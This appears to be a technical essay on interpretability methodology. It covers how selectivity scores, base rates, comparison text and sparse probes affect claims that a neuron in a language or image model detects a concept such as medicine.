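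Two features of the method make its scores hard to apply to domain neurons. First, it takes each unit's highest activation in a sentence, which favours units that peak on a single word over context neurons. Longer sentences also have more chances of a high activation, so a unit could appear to detect a concept only because the sentences containing that concept are longer. Second, positive sentences made up a far larger share of each test set than a domain does of ordinary text, and this rebalancing raises average precision.

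### The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet

The clearest comparison of selectivity scores on real units comes from image models. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined 5,210 hidden units of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They ran it on about 1.3 million photographs, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and computed several scores for each unit from the same activations.

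Earlier researchers had found many "object detectors" in such networks. Some called a unit a detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same object. Others used the class-mean index. By either standard, unit 1199 in layer fc6 was an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies, with 59 butterflies among its top 60 images and an index of 0.92.

The sample contained 1,241 Monarch butterflies, so those 59 were about 5% of them. Another 72 did not activate the unit at all, and the rest were spread over its whole range. The unit's best informedness was also high, at 0.82, but at the threshold that gave this score, roughly 99% of the images that activated the unit were not Monarch butterflies. Both results are possible because fewer than 0.2% of the images were Monarchs. A false-positive rate of 10% would therefore produce about 72,000 false positives against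 at most 1,241 hits.

Gale and colleagues call that 99% a false-alarm rate. It is one minus precision, but "false-alarm rate" often means the share of non-butterfly images that activate the unit.

The pattern held across the network. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined had a class-mean index above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-60 precision above 0.9. The best hidden unit in the network scored 8% on a stricter measure, the share of a category's images that activated a unit more than any image from another category did.

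The class-mean index performed worst. One unit had an index of 0.94 although only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most came from the relevant category. Another had an index of 0.93 with only one such image in its top 100. Many units have zero activation for most images, so their average activation across the other categories is close to zero, and a modest average for one category is enough to produce a high index. In a made-up example, a unit that responded to only one image got a perfect index of 1. The index can also be too low. In another made-up example, a unit responded strongly to every image but slightly more to those in one category, and its index was only 0.06 even though all of its top images came from that category.

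The index also did not identify a single category for each unit. Across fc7, the average index was 0.85 for a unit's best category and 0.83 for its second best. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the images that activated it most strongly were most often of orangutans.

Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion is a little too strong, since they tested only one set of labels. A unit that responds to butterflies in general would get false positives from ImageNet's other butterfly categories. However, those categories contain only a few thousand images, so they cannot account for most of the false positives at the informedness threshold.

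The problem with the scores comes from their arithmetic, so it isn't limited to AlexNet, an old image model. It will appear wherever the category is rare and many inputs produce little or no activation, including in medicine neurons.

### Testing the scores themselves

Five years later, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by giving them deliberately damaged labels. If a label describes a neuron correctly, a worse version of it should score lower. They used two kinds of damage:

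- The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "cardiology" for a medicine neuron.
- The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "science".

They ran both tests on real units from image models and GPT-2, and on simulated neurons that matched their label perfectly and fired on between 0.01% and about 50% of inputs. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases in every test. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve, IoU and F1.

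Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names precision and recall in their paper, as Huang and colleagues did, and the swap also affects several other scores. The percentages below are for real units.

| Name in the 2025 paper | Name used here | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
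| F1-score | F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | (Informedness + 1) / 2 | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Inverse AUC | AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Inverse AUPRC | Average precision of a neuron | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| MAD | Top half of the class-mean index | 59.8% | 99.3% |

The five passing scores include the precision-recall area that uses the label to predict the neuron. Suau and colleagues used the reverse, with the neuron predicting the label, and that version was borderline. It failed only for simulated neurons that fired on about half of all inputs, so the failure hardly matters for a domain that makes up a few percent of a corpus.

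The paper does not list the Matthews correlation separately, but it equals the Pearson correlation when both variables are binary. The simulated neurons were either on or off, so the Matthews correlation also passes the simulated tests.

The labels in the invented neuron example can be corrupted in the same way. Removing half of the 500,000 medical labels leaves 250,000, while doubling them means labeling another 500,000 random tokens from the rest of the sample as medical.

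| Score | Correct label | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision above 1 | 50% | 25% | 53% |
| Recall above 1 | 30% | 30% | 16% |
| F1 above 1 | 0.375 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Matthews correlation above 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Informedness above 0 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Class-mean index | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Average precision | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
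| Pearson correlation | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Precision rises when the label becomes too broad, so it cannot be relied on alone. A label such as "text" would give every neuron a precision of 100%. Informedness and AUROC barely change when half the medical tokens lose their label, because those tokens are few compared with the more than nine million others without the label. The class-mean index falls only slightly more.

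That weakness matters a great deal for polysemantic neurons, because a label such as "medicine" is too narrow for a neuron that also responds to something else. Suppose a neuron fires on all medical tokens and all source code tokens, which each make up 5% of the sample, and on nothing else. Half its firings are on code, yet its AUROC for medicine is 0.97, its informedness is 0.95 and its class-mean index is 0.90. Its F1 of 0.67, Pearson correlation of 0.69 and average precision of 0.50 are low enough that a reader could suspect a second meaning.

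Random damage only roughly imitates a mistake about meaning, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real categories that were narrower or broader than the correct one. Nearly all the scores that had passed before passed again. They also tested how well each score identified the right label for units whose meaning was known, mostly output units. Pearson correlation did best, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that every correct pairing scored above every incorrect one. F1 reached 0.81, AUROC 0.76, average precision 0.69 and precision alone 0.67.

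None of these results come from hidden MLP neurons in a language model. The GPT-2 units were outputs that each predict one of the 500 most common tokens, tested on 204,800 tokens of web text. The main evidence that the results apply to medicine neurons comes from the simulations, where the failures occur whenever a label is rare, whatever the kind of unit.

Passing is also a low bar, as the paper itself points out, and cosine similarity shows why. Cosine is Pearson correlation without first subtracting the averages:

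$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on token $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the token fits the label and 0 otherwise. For the invented neuron, the label "medicine" gets a cosine of 0.43 and the empty label "any text" gets 0.34. Adding 1 to every activation lowers the cosine for "medicine" to 0.33 and raises the one for "any text" to 0.95. The neuron is still just as selective, and the next layer's bias could cancel the change. Pearson correlation stays the same, so there is little reason to prefer cosine.

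The choice of text sample can also make an otherwise good score unreliable. Pearson correlation passed the extra-labels test on ordinary samples but failed it when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly. Bills and colleagues used samples of the second kind to score the neuron labels that GPT-4 wrote.

Precision among top examples remains popular partly because someone has to label only the inputs on which the neuron is highly active, whereas recall and F1 also require labels for all other inputs. This is a weak reason to prefer precision for domain neurons, because the Pile already provides a source label for every token.

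### Questions that a score leaves open

The invented neuron, with 50% precision and 30% recall, has an F1 of 0.375. A neuron that never fires outside medicine but fires on only 23% of medical tokens would have about the same F1, as would one that fires on every medical token but has 77% of its firings elsewhere. Reporting precision and recall at several thresholds distinguishes these cases, and a table of counts by activation band lets readers calculate other scores.

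Even the full table doesn't show what kind of text the non-medical tokens come from. Above an activation of 1, the invented neuron fires on 150,000 tokens from sources labeled non-medical. These might be medical text that the corpus files under other sources, in which case the neuron is more selective than its precision suggests, or they might be unrelated text such as Go code. Every score is the same in both cases, so somebody has to read a sample.

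A high score for one label also does not rule out others. Suau and colleagues compared the top 1% of units for different concepts in RoBERTa. The sets for the furniture senses of "chair" and "table" had an overlap of 0.46 (shared units divided by all units in either set). A neuron that scores high for medicine also needs scores for biology, chemistry and academic writing, and the best of these labels can still be wrong if the right one was not tested.

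There is no agreed value above which a neuron deserves its label. Gale and colleagues suggest one possible standard for a detector, which is that at some threshold it should fire on most members of the category (recall above 50%) and most of its firings should be on that category (precision above 50%). The invented neuron fails this standard at all four thresholds in the table.

Even a sound score can mislead if its threshold is too low. Network Dissection, a method for labelling units in image models, counts a unit as a detector for a concept if their intersection over union (IoU) is above 0.04. One unit in the image model GoogLeNet had an IoU of 0.11 for buses, the highest in its layer, but none of the 100 images that activated it most strongly in Gale and colleagues' sample came from a bus category. The two measurements used different image collections, which may explain part of the gap.

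Large token counts can make a score look more certain than it is. If a medical abstract has 250 tokens, the 500,000 medical tokens in the example come from only 2,000 abstracts. A context neuron tends to be on or off for long stretches, so those tokens are far from independent. Resampling whole documents gives a more accurate margin of error than resampling tokens.

Even a perfect score would not show that the model needs the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with an extra term in the training objective that rewarded or penalised a high class-mean index. In one network they cut the average index by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and in another, lower selectivity improved accuracy by more than two percentage points. Raising selectivity above its normal level reduced accuracy in every network they tested.

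## How the comparison text changes the result

The invented neuron has a precision of 50% above an activation of 1 in a sample where 5% of the tokens are medical. If half the tokens were medical, its precision at the same threshold would be 95%. Precision also depends on the kind of non-medical text in the sample. A neuron that fires on all scientific writing looks like a medicine neuron if the rest of the sample is chat logs and novels.

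### One neuron at five base rates

Precision depends on recall $r$, the base rate $p$ and the false-alarm rate $f$, which is the share of non-medical tokens on which the neuron fires. A sample of $N$ tokens contains $pN$ medical tokens, and the neuron fires on $rpN$ of them. It also fires on $f(1-p)N$ of the others. Dividing the medical firings by all firings cancels $N$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

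Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem. It is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a threshold of 1, the invented neuron has $r$ = 0.30 and $f$ = 0.0158, so $r/f$ is 19. When 5% of the text is medical, the odds that a random token is medical are 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 19 gives even odds, or 50% precision. When half of the text is medical, the odds start even and become 19 to 1, or 95% precision.

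| Base rate | Precision above 1 | F1 above 1 | F1 above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3% | 37% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 11% | 70% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.46 | 0.68 |

The last two columns show that the base rate can even change which threshold looks best. Brabec and colleagues show that changing only the base rate can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers on F1 or on the area under the precision-recall curve. The same could happen to the ranking of two candidate medicine neurons.

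Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the base rate, and neither does AUROC, as Williams (2020) explains in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*. Average precision does depend on it, so the invented neuron's score rises from 0.24 to 0.73 in a half-medical sample, but an unrelated neuron's score also rises, from 0.05 to 0.5.

Published scores often come from rebalanced text. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons for the Pile's sources using a 2023 dataset with nine sources, so the average source made up 11% of it. In the Pile itself, PubMed abstracts make up about 3% of the text. A neuron like the invented one would have a precision of 70% if its source made up 11% of the text, and 37% if it made up 3%.

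To correct for this, Brabec and colleagues recommend measuring $r$ and $f$ as accurately as possible and calculating precision for any base rate of interest. They advise against building a sample with a realistic base rate, because it may contain too few examples of the rare class.

The false-alarm rate $f$ needs particular care when medical text is rare. In 1,000 independent non-medical tokens, the invented neuron would fire about 16 times, give or take 4, so the estimate of $f$ could easily be off by a quarter. An error of that size can put the precision estimate anywhere from 44% to 57% if 5% of the tokens are medical, but only from 94% to 96% if half are.

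### The arXiv title neuron

Gurnee and colleagues searched the opening 1,024 tokens of arXiv papers for neurons that fire on the paper's title. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles.

Both results can be true because an F1 above 0.95 implies a precision above 90% only on the sample used to compute it. Positive tokens made up about 26% of the data on average across the LaTeX features studied, whereas a 15-token title makes up about 1.5% of a paper's first 1,024 tokens. If the title data also had 26% positive tokens, a precision of 90% on that data would correspond to less than 30% on the papers themselves.

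Gurnee and colleagues attribute missed triggers to how negative examples are sampled. A researcher with no specific alternative in mind will probably compare titles with random other tokens, among which any rare trigger is easy to miss. Plots can also hide a rare trigger if they scale the histograms for titles and other tokens to the same height. Raw counts show how often the neuron fires on tokens that aren't titles.

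The discovery was fairly harmless here, because "heading" is a sensible label for both kinds of title. But a neuron whose other firings had nothing to do with titles could have produced the same F1 and raw counts.

### Near and far negatives

A random sample of web text cannot show whether a neuron responds specifically to medical text or more broadly to scientific, formal or biological text, because it contains too little non-medical text of these kinds. Gurnee and colleagues describe this problem for a neuron that seems to respond to politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron for politicians looks the same as one for politics in general. If the dataset contains politicians' names and random tokens, a neuron for politicians looks the same as one for people, since few random tokens name anyone.

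The machine learning term for the missing examples is "near miss", which *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) traces to work by Winston in 1970. If the concept is an arch, two pillars that touch each other under a roof are a near miss, while a tower of cubes is a far miss. If the concept is medicine, a veterinary case report is a near miss and Go code is a far miss.

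If one document in a thousand is veterinary, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing none. Huang and colleagues make a similar calculation for the labels that GPT-4 wrote. A label might be "the years 2000 and 2001" when the neuron fires only on "2000". The scoring used five random excerpts, so the chance that any of them contains "2001" is about five times the share of all excerpts that do. If none of them does, the wrong label can get a perfect score.

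*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested methods for detecting a concept in a model's activations, using both all negatives and only hard ones. The hard negatives were texts on a related topic that avoided the concept itself. An activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.877 with all negatives and 0.756 with only the hard ones. The paper's own method fell much less, from 0.892 to 0.856, so the gap between these two methods grew from 0.015 to 0.100. The test covered ten concepts with only 48 hard negatives in total, and it did not involve MLP neurons.

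Papers still differ in the comparison text they use. *DECODE* (2026) scores explanations of sparse-autoencoder features against randomly sampled text that does not activate the feature. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses ten excerpts with zero activation and ten near misses as the negatives for each feature.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

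Negatives also determine whether a test can reveal that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" has an intersection over union of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. Without the bear, monkey and flamingo, "animal" would also score 1, because every animal left in the test would be a pet.

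Gurnee and colleagues found athlete neurons in Pythia-6.9B using passages from the Pile that ended in the name of an athlete from one of five sports, and they recorded activations on the surname. Most of these neurons turned out to respond to a sport in general, not just to its athletes. This broader response could not have appeared in the original data, which compared athletes only with other athletes.

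The data can also explain why a neuron that apparently responds to Canada looked like a hockey neuron. The negative examples were the names of baseball, basketball, soccer and American football players, few of whom are likely to be Canadian, so nationality alone could separate many hockey players from the rest. Testing the neuron on the names of Canadian politicians and Swedish hockey players would have distinguished the two labels.

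Two verb neurons in the same model show errors in opposite directions:

- L8.N8915 had high recall and low precision for passive verbs. It fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that modify a noun, such as "given" in "the drug given to patients".
- L9.N7566 had high precision and low recall for verbs. It fired on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on several other verb forms.

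Neither neuron matches a category from a grammar book. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a model's features follow categories people find convenient. A neuron might respond to clinical trials and diagnostic tests but not anatomy, and it would then show moderate recall when measured against a single "medicine" category.

The examples used to write a label also affect how broad it is. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used a language model to label sparse-autoencoder features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Labels based on the most strongly activating examples were specific and excluded non-activating text well, but they missed many weaker activations. Labels based on examples from the full range of activation strengths covered more of the weaker activations but were sometimes too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues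 add that the choice of non-activating examples needs further work.

### Source and subject

The Pile's labels make it easy to confuse medicine with the way medical researchers write. PubMed abstracts have a recognisable style, with sample sizes, p-values and words such as "Methods" and "Conclusions". To separate subject from style, a test needs medical text written in a different style, as well as text on other subjects written in the style of PubMed abstracts.

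| | Written like a journal abstract | Written in another style |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical** | Abstract of a drug trial | Hospital scene in a novel |
| **Not medical** | Abstract on soil erosion | Travel guide |

A neuron that responds to the subject should fire across the top row, and one that responds to the style should fire down the left column. A neuron that fires only on the drug trial probably responds to medical research writing, which is narrower than medicine.

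The Pile labels text by source rather than subject, so a hospital scene in a novel would raise the false-alarm rate of a true medicine neuron, and a PubMed abstract on plant genetics would lower its recall. Code labels have a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that many of their code neurons do not fire inside comments, although every comment in a Go file is labeled "Go".

One way to hold style constant is to rewrite the same passage. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect concepts in language models, takes the positive and negative examples for some concepts from the same source passage and removes or replaces the words that mark the concept. A medical version could turn a trial of a drug on patients into a trial of a fertiliser on wheat and keep the sentence structure and statistics.

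Researchers can also choose comparison text that differs from the target text only in the property of interest. Gurnee and colleagues used the proceedings of the European Parliament to search for language neurons. The French and German texts there have similar topics and style, so those can't explain why a neuron fires on French but not German. The neuron might still respond only to French parliamentary speech, and testing that requires French text from other sources.

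### Tokens and document averages

In their 2023 search for context neurons, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over a passage. They note that this average cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to French from one that responds only to French nouns, so they then examined activations on individual tokens.

Two neurons with the same average activation can have very different recall. In a 250-token abstract, a neuron with an activation of 0.4 on every token and a neuron with an activation of 10 on ten drug-name tokens and zero elsewhere both average 0.4. At a threshold of zero, the first has a recall of 100% on the abstract and the second has 4%.

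Averages can also make a neuron look more selective. If an activation above 1 counts as firing, the invented neuron fires on 30% of medical tokens and 1.6% of others. If those firings were spread evenly, a 250-token document would contain about 75 of them if it were medical and about 4 if it were not. A cutoff of 20 firings per document would then give an F1 close to 1, compared with 0.375 for individual tokens. But the firings on non-medical tokens probably cluster in certain documents, such as biology papers, and those documents would still pass the cutoff.

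Both measurements are useful if the claim matches what was measured. The claim "this neuron identifies medical documents" needs a measurement over documents, and "this neuron fires only in medical text" needs one over tokens. Very short excerpts are also a problem for context neurons. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token excerpts and expected poor descriptions of features that stay active over longer stretches of text.

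### A test set for "medicine"

A test set for a suspected medicine neuron needs medical text in several styles, near neighbours that are not medical, and unrelated text. One possible version is:

| Kind of text | Counts as | What frequent firing would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts of clinical studies | Medical | The neuron works on the easiest case |
| Health news and patient leaflets | Medical | It responds to medicine outside research |
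| Hospital scenes in novels | Medical | It does not need factual or formal text |
| Biology papers with no medical content | Near negative | "Biological" may be a better label |
| Veterinary case reports | Near negative | It responds to clinical work on any species |
| Abstracts in physics and economics | Near negative | It responds to scientific or formal writing |
| Business news about drug companies | Near negative | It responds to medical vocabulary |
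| Go code, court opinions, travel guides | Far negative | It has an unrelated second feature |
| Random web text | Far negative | It fires often in ordinary use |

Before they see any activations, researchers need to decide whether each topic in the middle column counts as medical. Otherwise they could easily include veterinary medicine, which is medicine in one ordinary sense, only if the neuron fires on it. They also need to read the random web text and move any medical pages to the medical group.

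The excerpts should have the same length and come from similar positions in their documents. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a dataset for scoring explanations in which every activating excerpt had its strongest token exactly in the middle, while the negatives had marks in other places. A rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked scored higher than language models that read the explanation. A medicine test would have a similarly trivial difference if the abstracts started at their first word and the web pages started halfway through.

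The results need a separate firing rate for each row. Suppose the invented neuron's 150,000 non-medical firings above 1 divide up like this:

| Non-medical text | Tokens | Firings | Share of tokens with a firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 190,000 | 57,000 | 30% |
| Veterinary reports | 9,500 | 2,850 | 30% |
| Other scientific writing | 475,000 | 38,000 | 8% |
| Everything else | 8,825,500 | 52,150 | 0.6% |

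The neuron fires as often on biology text as on medical text, which the overall false-alarm rate of 1.6% does not show. In a test with equal amounts of medical text and "everything else", its precision would be 98%. With biology papers in place of "everything else", its precision would be 50%, no better than chance. Both tests have the same base rate, so the rebalancing formula cannot convert one result into the other without a new value of $f$.

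### When is a broad response one feature?

These counts suggest a broader label. The table below scores three labels on the same firings.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50% | 30% | 0.38 |
| Medicine, biology and veterinary science | 70% | 30% | 0.42 |
| All scientific writing | 83% | 21% | 0.34 |

"Biomedical" has the highest F1 of the three labels. Extending the label to all scientific writing raises precision further, but it also adds many tokens on which the neuron does not fire.

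We can't tell from the scores alone whether "biomedical" is one feature. If the 59,850 firings in biology and veterinary text had occurred in the same amount of Go code instead, most people would call the neuron polysemantic, but the label "medicine or Go code" would have the same precision (70%) and F1 (0.42).

Gurnee and colleagues describe a partial check in which the researcher clusters the texts that strongly activate a neuron and looks for a shared meaning. A single clear cluster is evidence for one feature. Several clusters may also share a meaning, as with the cutlery neuron, so the researcher still has to decide whether they count as one feature.

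Testing a label on new text makes the choice of label less arbitrary. Someone who proposes "biomedical" after looking at medicine and biology text can test it on kinds of text not used to choose the label, such as dentistry, nursing notes and reports on crop diseases. If the label is right, the neuron should fire on all of them, preferably at similar rates. The label "medicine or Go code" gives no prediction for crop diseases and can be extended only by adding items to the list. If the neuron fires on dentistry and nursing notes but not on crop diseases, "biomedical" is too broad, and the next label to test might be health care for people and animals.

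## Finding a domain's best neuron with sparse probes

Probing starts with a label and looks for neurons that predict it, whereas reading top examples starts with a neuron and looks for a label. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as "is in French", from a model's internal activations. A sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons, so setting $k = 1$ makes it a search for the single neuron that best predicts the label. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues ran this search on seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features in ten groups.

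### The search, step by step

For a domain such as PubMed abstracts, the procedure is:

1. Label the text. The dataset for the Pile's sources has 8,413 sequences of 512 tokens, about 4.3 million tokens in all. Each of its nine sources becomes a separate yes-or-no question, such as PubMed abstracts against the other eight.
2. Run the model and record every MLP neuron's activation on every token.
3. Average each neuron's activations over the sequence, so that each sequence has one number per neuron. Features of single tokens, such as verbs, skip this step.
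4. In each layer, keep the 1,024 neurons whose averages differ most between the domain and the other text.
5. Choose $k$ of those neurons.
6. Fit a logistic regression that uses only the chosen neurons.
7. Compute F1 on held-out text, and report the layer with the highest score.

The filter in step 4 scores neuron $j$ by the difference of class means:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

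Here $P$ is the set of sequences in the domain, $N$ is the set of all others, and $a_{ij}$ is the neuron's average activation on sequence $i$. The classifier in step 6 estimates the probability that a sequence belongs to the domain:

$$\Pr(\text{domain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j a_j)}}, \qquad |S| \le k$$

With one neuron and a positive $\beta_1$, the probe outputs "yes" whenever the neuron's average activation exceeds $-\beta_0/\beta_1$. If $\beta_1$ is negative, the probe outputs "yes" when the activation is low, so the "best neuron for medicine" could be one that activates less on medical text than on other text. The formula for $s_j$ above, from the paper's appendix, ranks such neurons last, but the main text describes the filter with absolute differences, which would keep them.

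Gurnee and colleagues weighted the two classes equally when fitting the probes. About 11% of the sequences come from any one source, so an unweighted probe could reach about 89% accuracy by always predicting "no". Equal weighting lowers the threshold, which raises recall and usually reduces precision.

Choosing the neurons in step 5 is easy for $k = 1$ but quickly becomes hard as $k$ grows. A layer of Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons and about 300 trillion possible sets of five. Adaptive thresholding avoids testing most of these sets. It fits a classifier on many neurons, keeps those with the largest coefficients, and repeats with the remaining neurons until only $k$ are left. This is fast, but an early cut may remove a neuron that would have been useful later.

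Optimal sparse probing instead tries to find the best set of neurons and prove that no other set does better. The solver maintains a lower bound on the error that any allowed set could achieve, and stops when the error of its best set so far reaches that bound. To limit the running time, Gurnee and colleagues gave the solver only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached at larger $k$. The guarantee therefore applies only to those 50 neurons, and only when the solver finishes in time.

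The table gives average F1 on held-out text across models and features, using the best layer in each case.

| How the neurons are chosen | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 4 | $k$ = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest coefficients of a dense probe | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
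| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For a single neuron, the simplest method does as well as any other. Optimal search scores slightly lower at $k = 1$ because it minimises an error on the training text, while the score is F1 on the test text.

Finding the best single neuron doesn't require a special solver. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of a model for tabular data, fits a separate logistic regression to every neuron and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. This is equivalent to optimal search at $k = 1$ and takes less compute.

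Trying every neuron also avoids the mean difference's dependence on a neuron's scale. Suppose one neuron averages 0.5 on medical text and 0 on other text, with hardly any variation, while another averages 6 on medical text and 4 on other text but varies widely on both. The first separates the two kinds of text almost perfectly, but the second has four times the mean difference. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which probes learned features instead of neurons, corrects for scale by dividing each feature's activations by its mean nonzero activation before ranking.

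### French, Go code and patents

Gurnee and colleagues searched for context neurons in three datasets: nine languages in the proceedings of the European Parliament, nine programming languages on GitHub, and nine sources from the Pile. They found neurons that appeared to be active almost only in French, almost only in Go code, and almost only in US patents. An appendix has 21 more examples, with language neurons from Pythia-70M, code neurons from Pythia-1B, and source neurons from Pythia-6.9B.

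Averages alone could not establish this, so the team recorded each neuron's activation on every token and compared the distributions inside and outside the context. They also compared activations on the same token across contexts. For example, many programming languages use the keyword "return", but neuron 1B.L6.N3108 (neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia-1B) activates on it only in Go.

I find that comparison the most convincing part of the evidence because the token is identical in every language. A neuron that detected words common in Go would also respond to "return" in Python. N3108's activation must therefore depend on the surrounding code, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one function of such neurons is to distinguish between uses of a token that appears in several contexts.

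The published lists show the tokens with the largest differences, so they do not show how many tokens a neuron fails to separate. The histograms are better evidence on that point because they cover all tokens. The team also set each neuron to zero, which made the model's predictions worse mainly in the matching context.

The same check would work for a medicine neuron. A researcher could compare its activation on "the", "culture" and "discharge" in PubMed abstracts and in other text. A neuron that is active on "the" only in abstracts responds to context, while one that is active on "patients" everywhere and never on "the" responds to vocabulary.

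Gurnee and colleagues say that the context neurons "appear to be genuinely monosemantic" but do not claim to have proved it. A proof would require defining the feature exactly and then checking the neuron against that definition on billions of tokens. Even "French" is hard to define exactly, because it is unclear whether surnames and loanwords count. In 2023 the team knew of no rigorous demonstration that any neuron in a transformer language model is monosemantic.

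The probe is nearly useless for finding a rare second feature. A trigger that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about four times in the dataset of Pile sources. Averaging also dilutes the neuron's response, since an activation of 10 on one token adds only 0.02 to the average of a 512-token sequence.

### What a high score means

Some neuron always scores highest for a label, so finding it means little until its score is compared with something. Gurnee and colleagues found no good neurons for two kinds of feature. One was whether a factual statement was false. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising with $k$ until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The team thinks even that probe detected a reaction to unexpected words, not falsehood.

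Large probes easily reach high accuracy. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), all 148 concepts tested were perfectly separable on the training examples because there were far more dimensions than examples. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that even on the hidden units of an untrained model, a linear probe had a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled.

A one-neuron probe fits only two parameters, so it cannot succeed in the same way, but an untrained model is still a useful control. French and German contain different tokens, and even a neuron with random weights will probably have a slightly different average activation on each. If the best neuron in an untrained Pythia had an F1 of 0.7 for French, a score of 0.75 in the trained model would be weak evidence that training had made the neuron selective for French.

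The score also depends on the dataset as much as on the neuron. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the match between a neuron and a concept with respect to a particular set of probing inputs. Researchers commonly treat a neuron as representing a concept if its activation can classify that concept.

The nine Pile sources are a limited set for finding a medicine neuron. Besides PubMed abstracts, they are GitHub, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, court opinions, Hacker News, arXiv, the Enron emails and patents. They exclude full biomedical articles from PubMed Central and contain little text that closely resembles medical abstracts, so neurons for medicine, for biology and for abstracts of any kind could all score well. The score also doesn't measure whether the winning neuron fires on text about cooking or text in Portuguese.

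Sparse probes can also miss redundant neurons. If two neurons fire on the same medical text, a one-neuron probe returns only the one that scores slightly higher, and a two-neuron probe may leave out the other because it adds no new information. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeatedly removing the selected neuron and searching again.

### The best of 36,864 neurons

The highest score among thousands of neurons tends to overstate how well that neuron predicts the label. Each score depends partly on chance variation in the sample, and chance is likely to have raised the highest one. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

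The size of the effect is easy to estimate for neurons that have nothing to do with the label. The AUROC of one such neuron varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of medical and other documents. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small each have 36,864 MLP neurons. Among that many independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is typically about 4.2 standard errors above the average.

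| Documents, half of them medical | Usual range for one unrelated neuron | Best of 36,864 unrelated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.53 |

With 200 documents, someone could find a "medicine neuron" with an AUROC of 0.67 in a model that had none. Real neurons are correlated, so the effective number of draws is smaller and the selection bias is somewhat weaker.

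Choosing the neuron on one set of documents and scoring it on a separate set removes the bias. If the chosen neuron is unrelated to the label, its expected AUROC on the new documents is 0.5, because the luck that got it chosen does not carry over. A neuron that does predict the label keeps most of its score and loses only the part due to luck.

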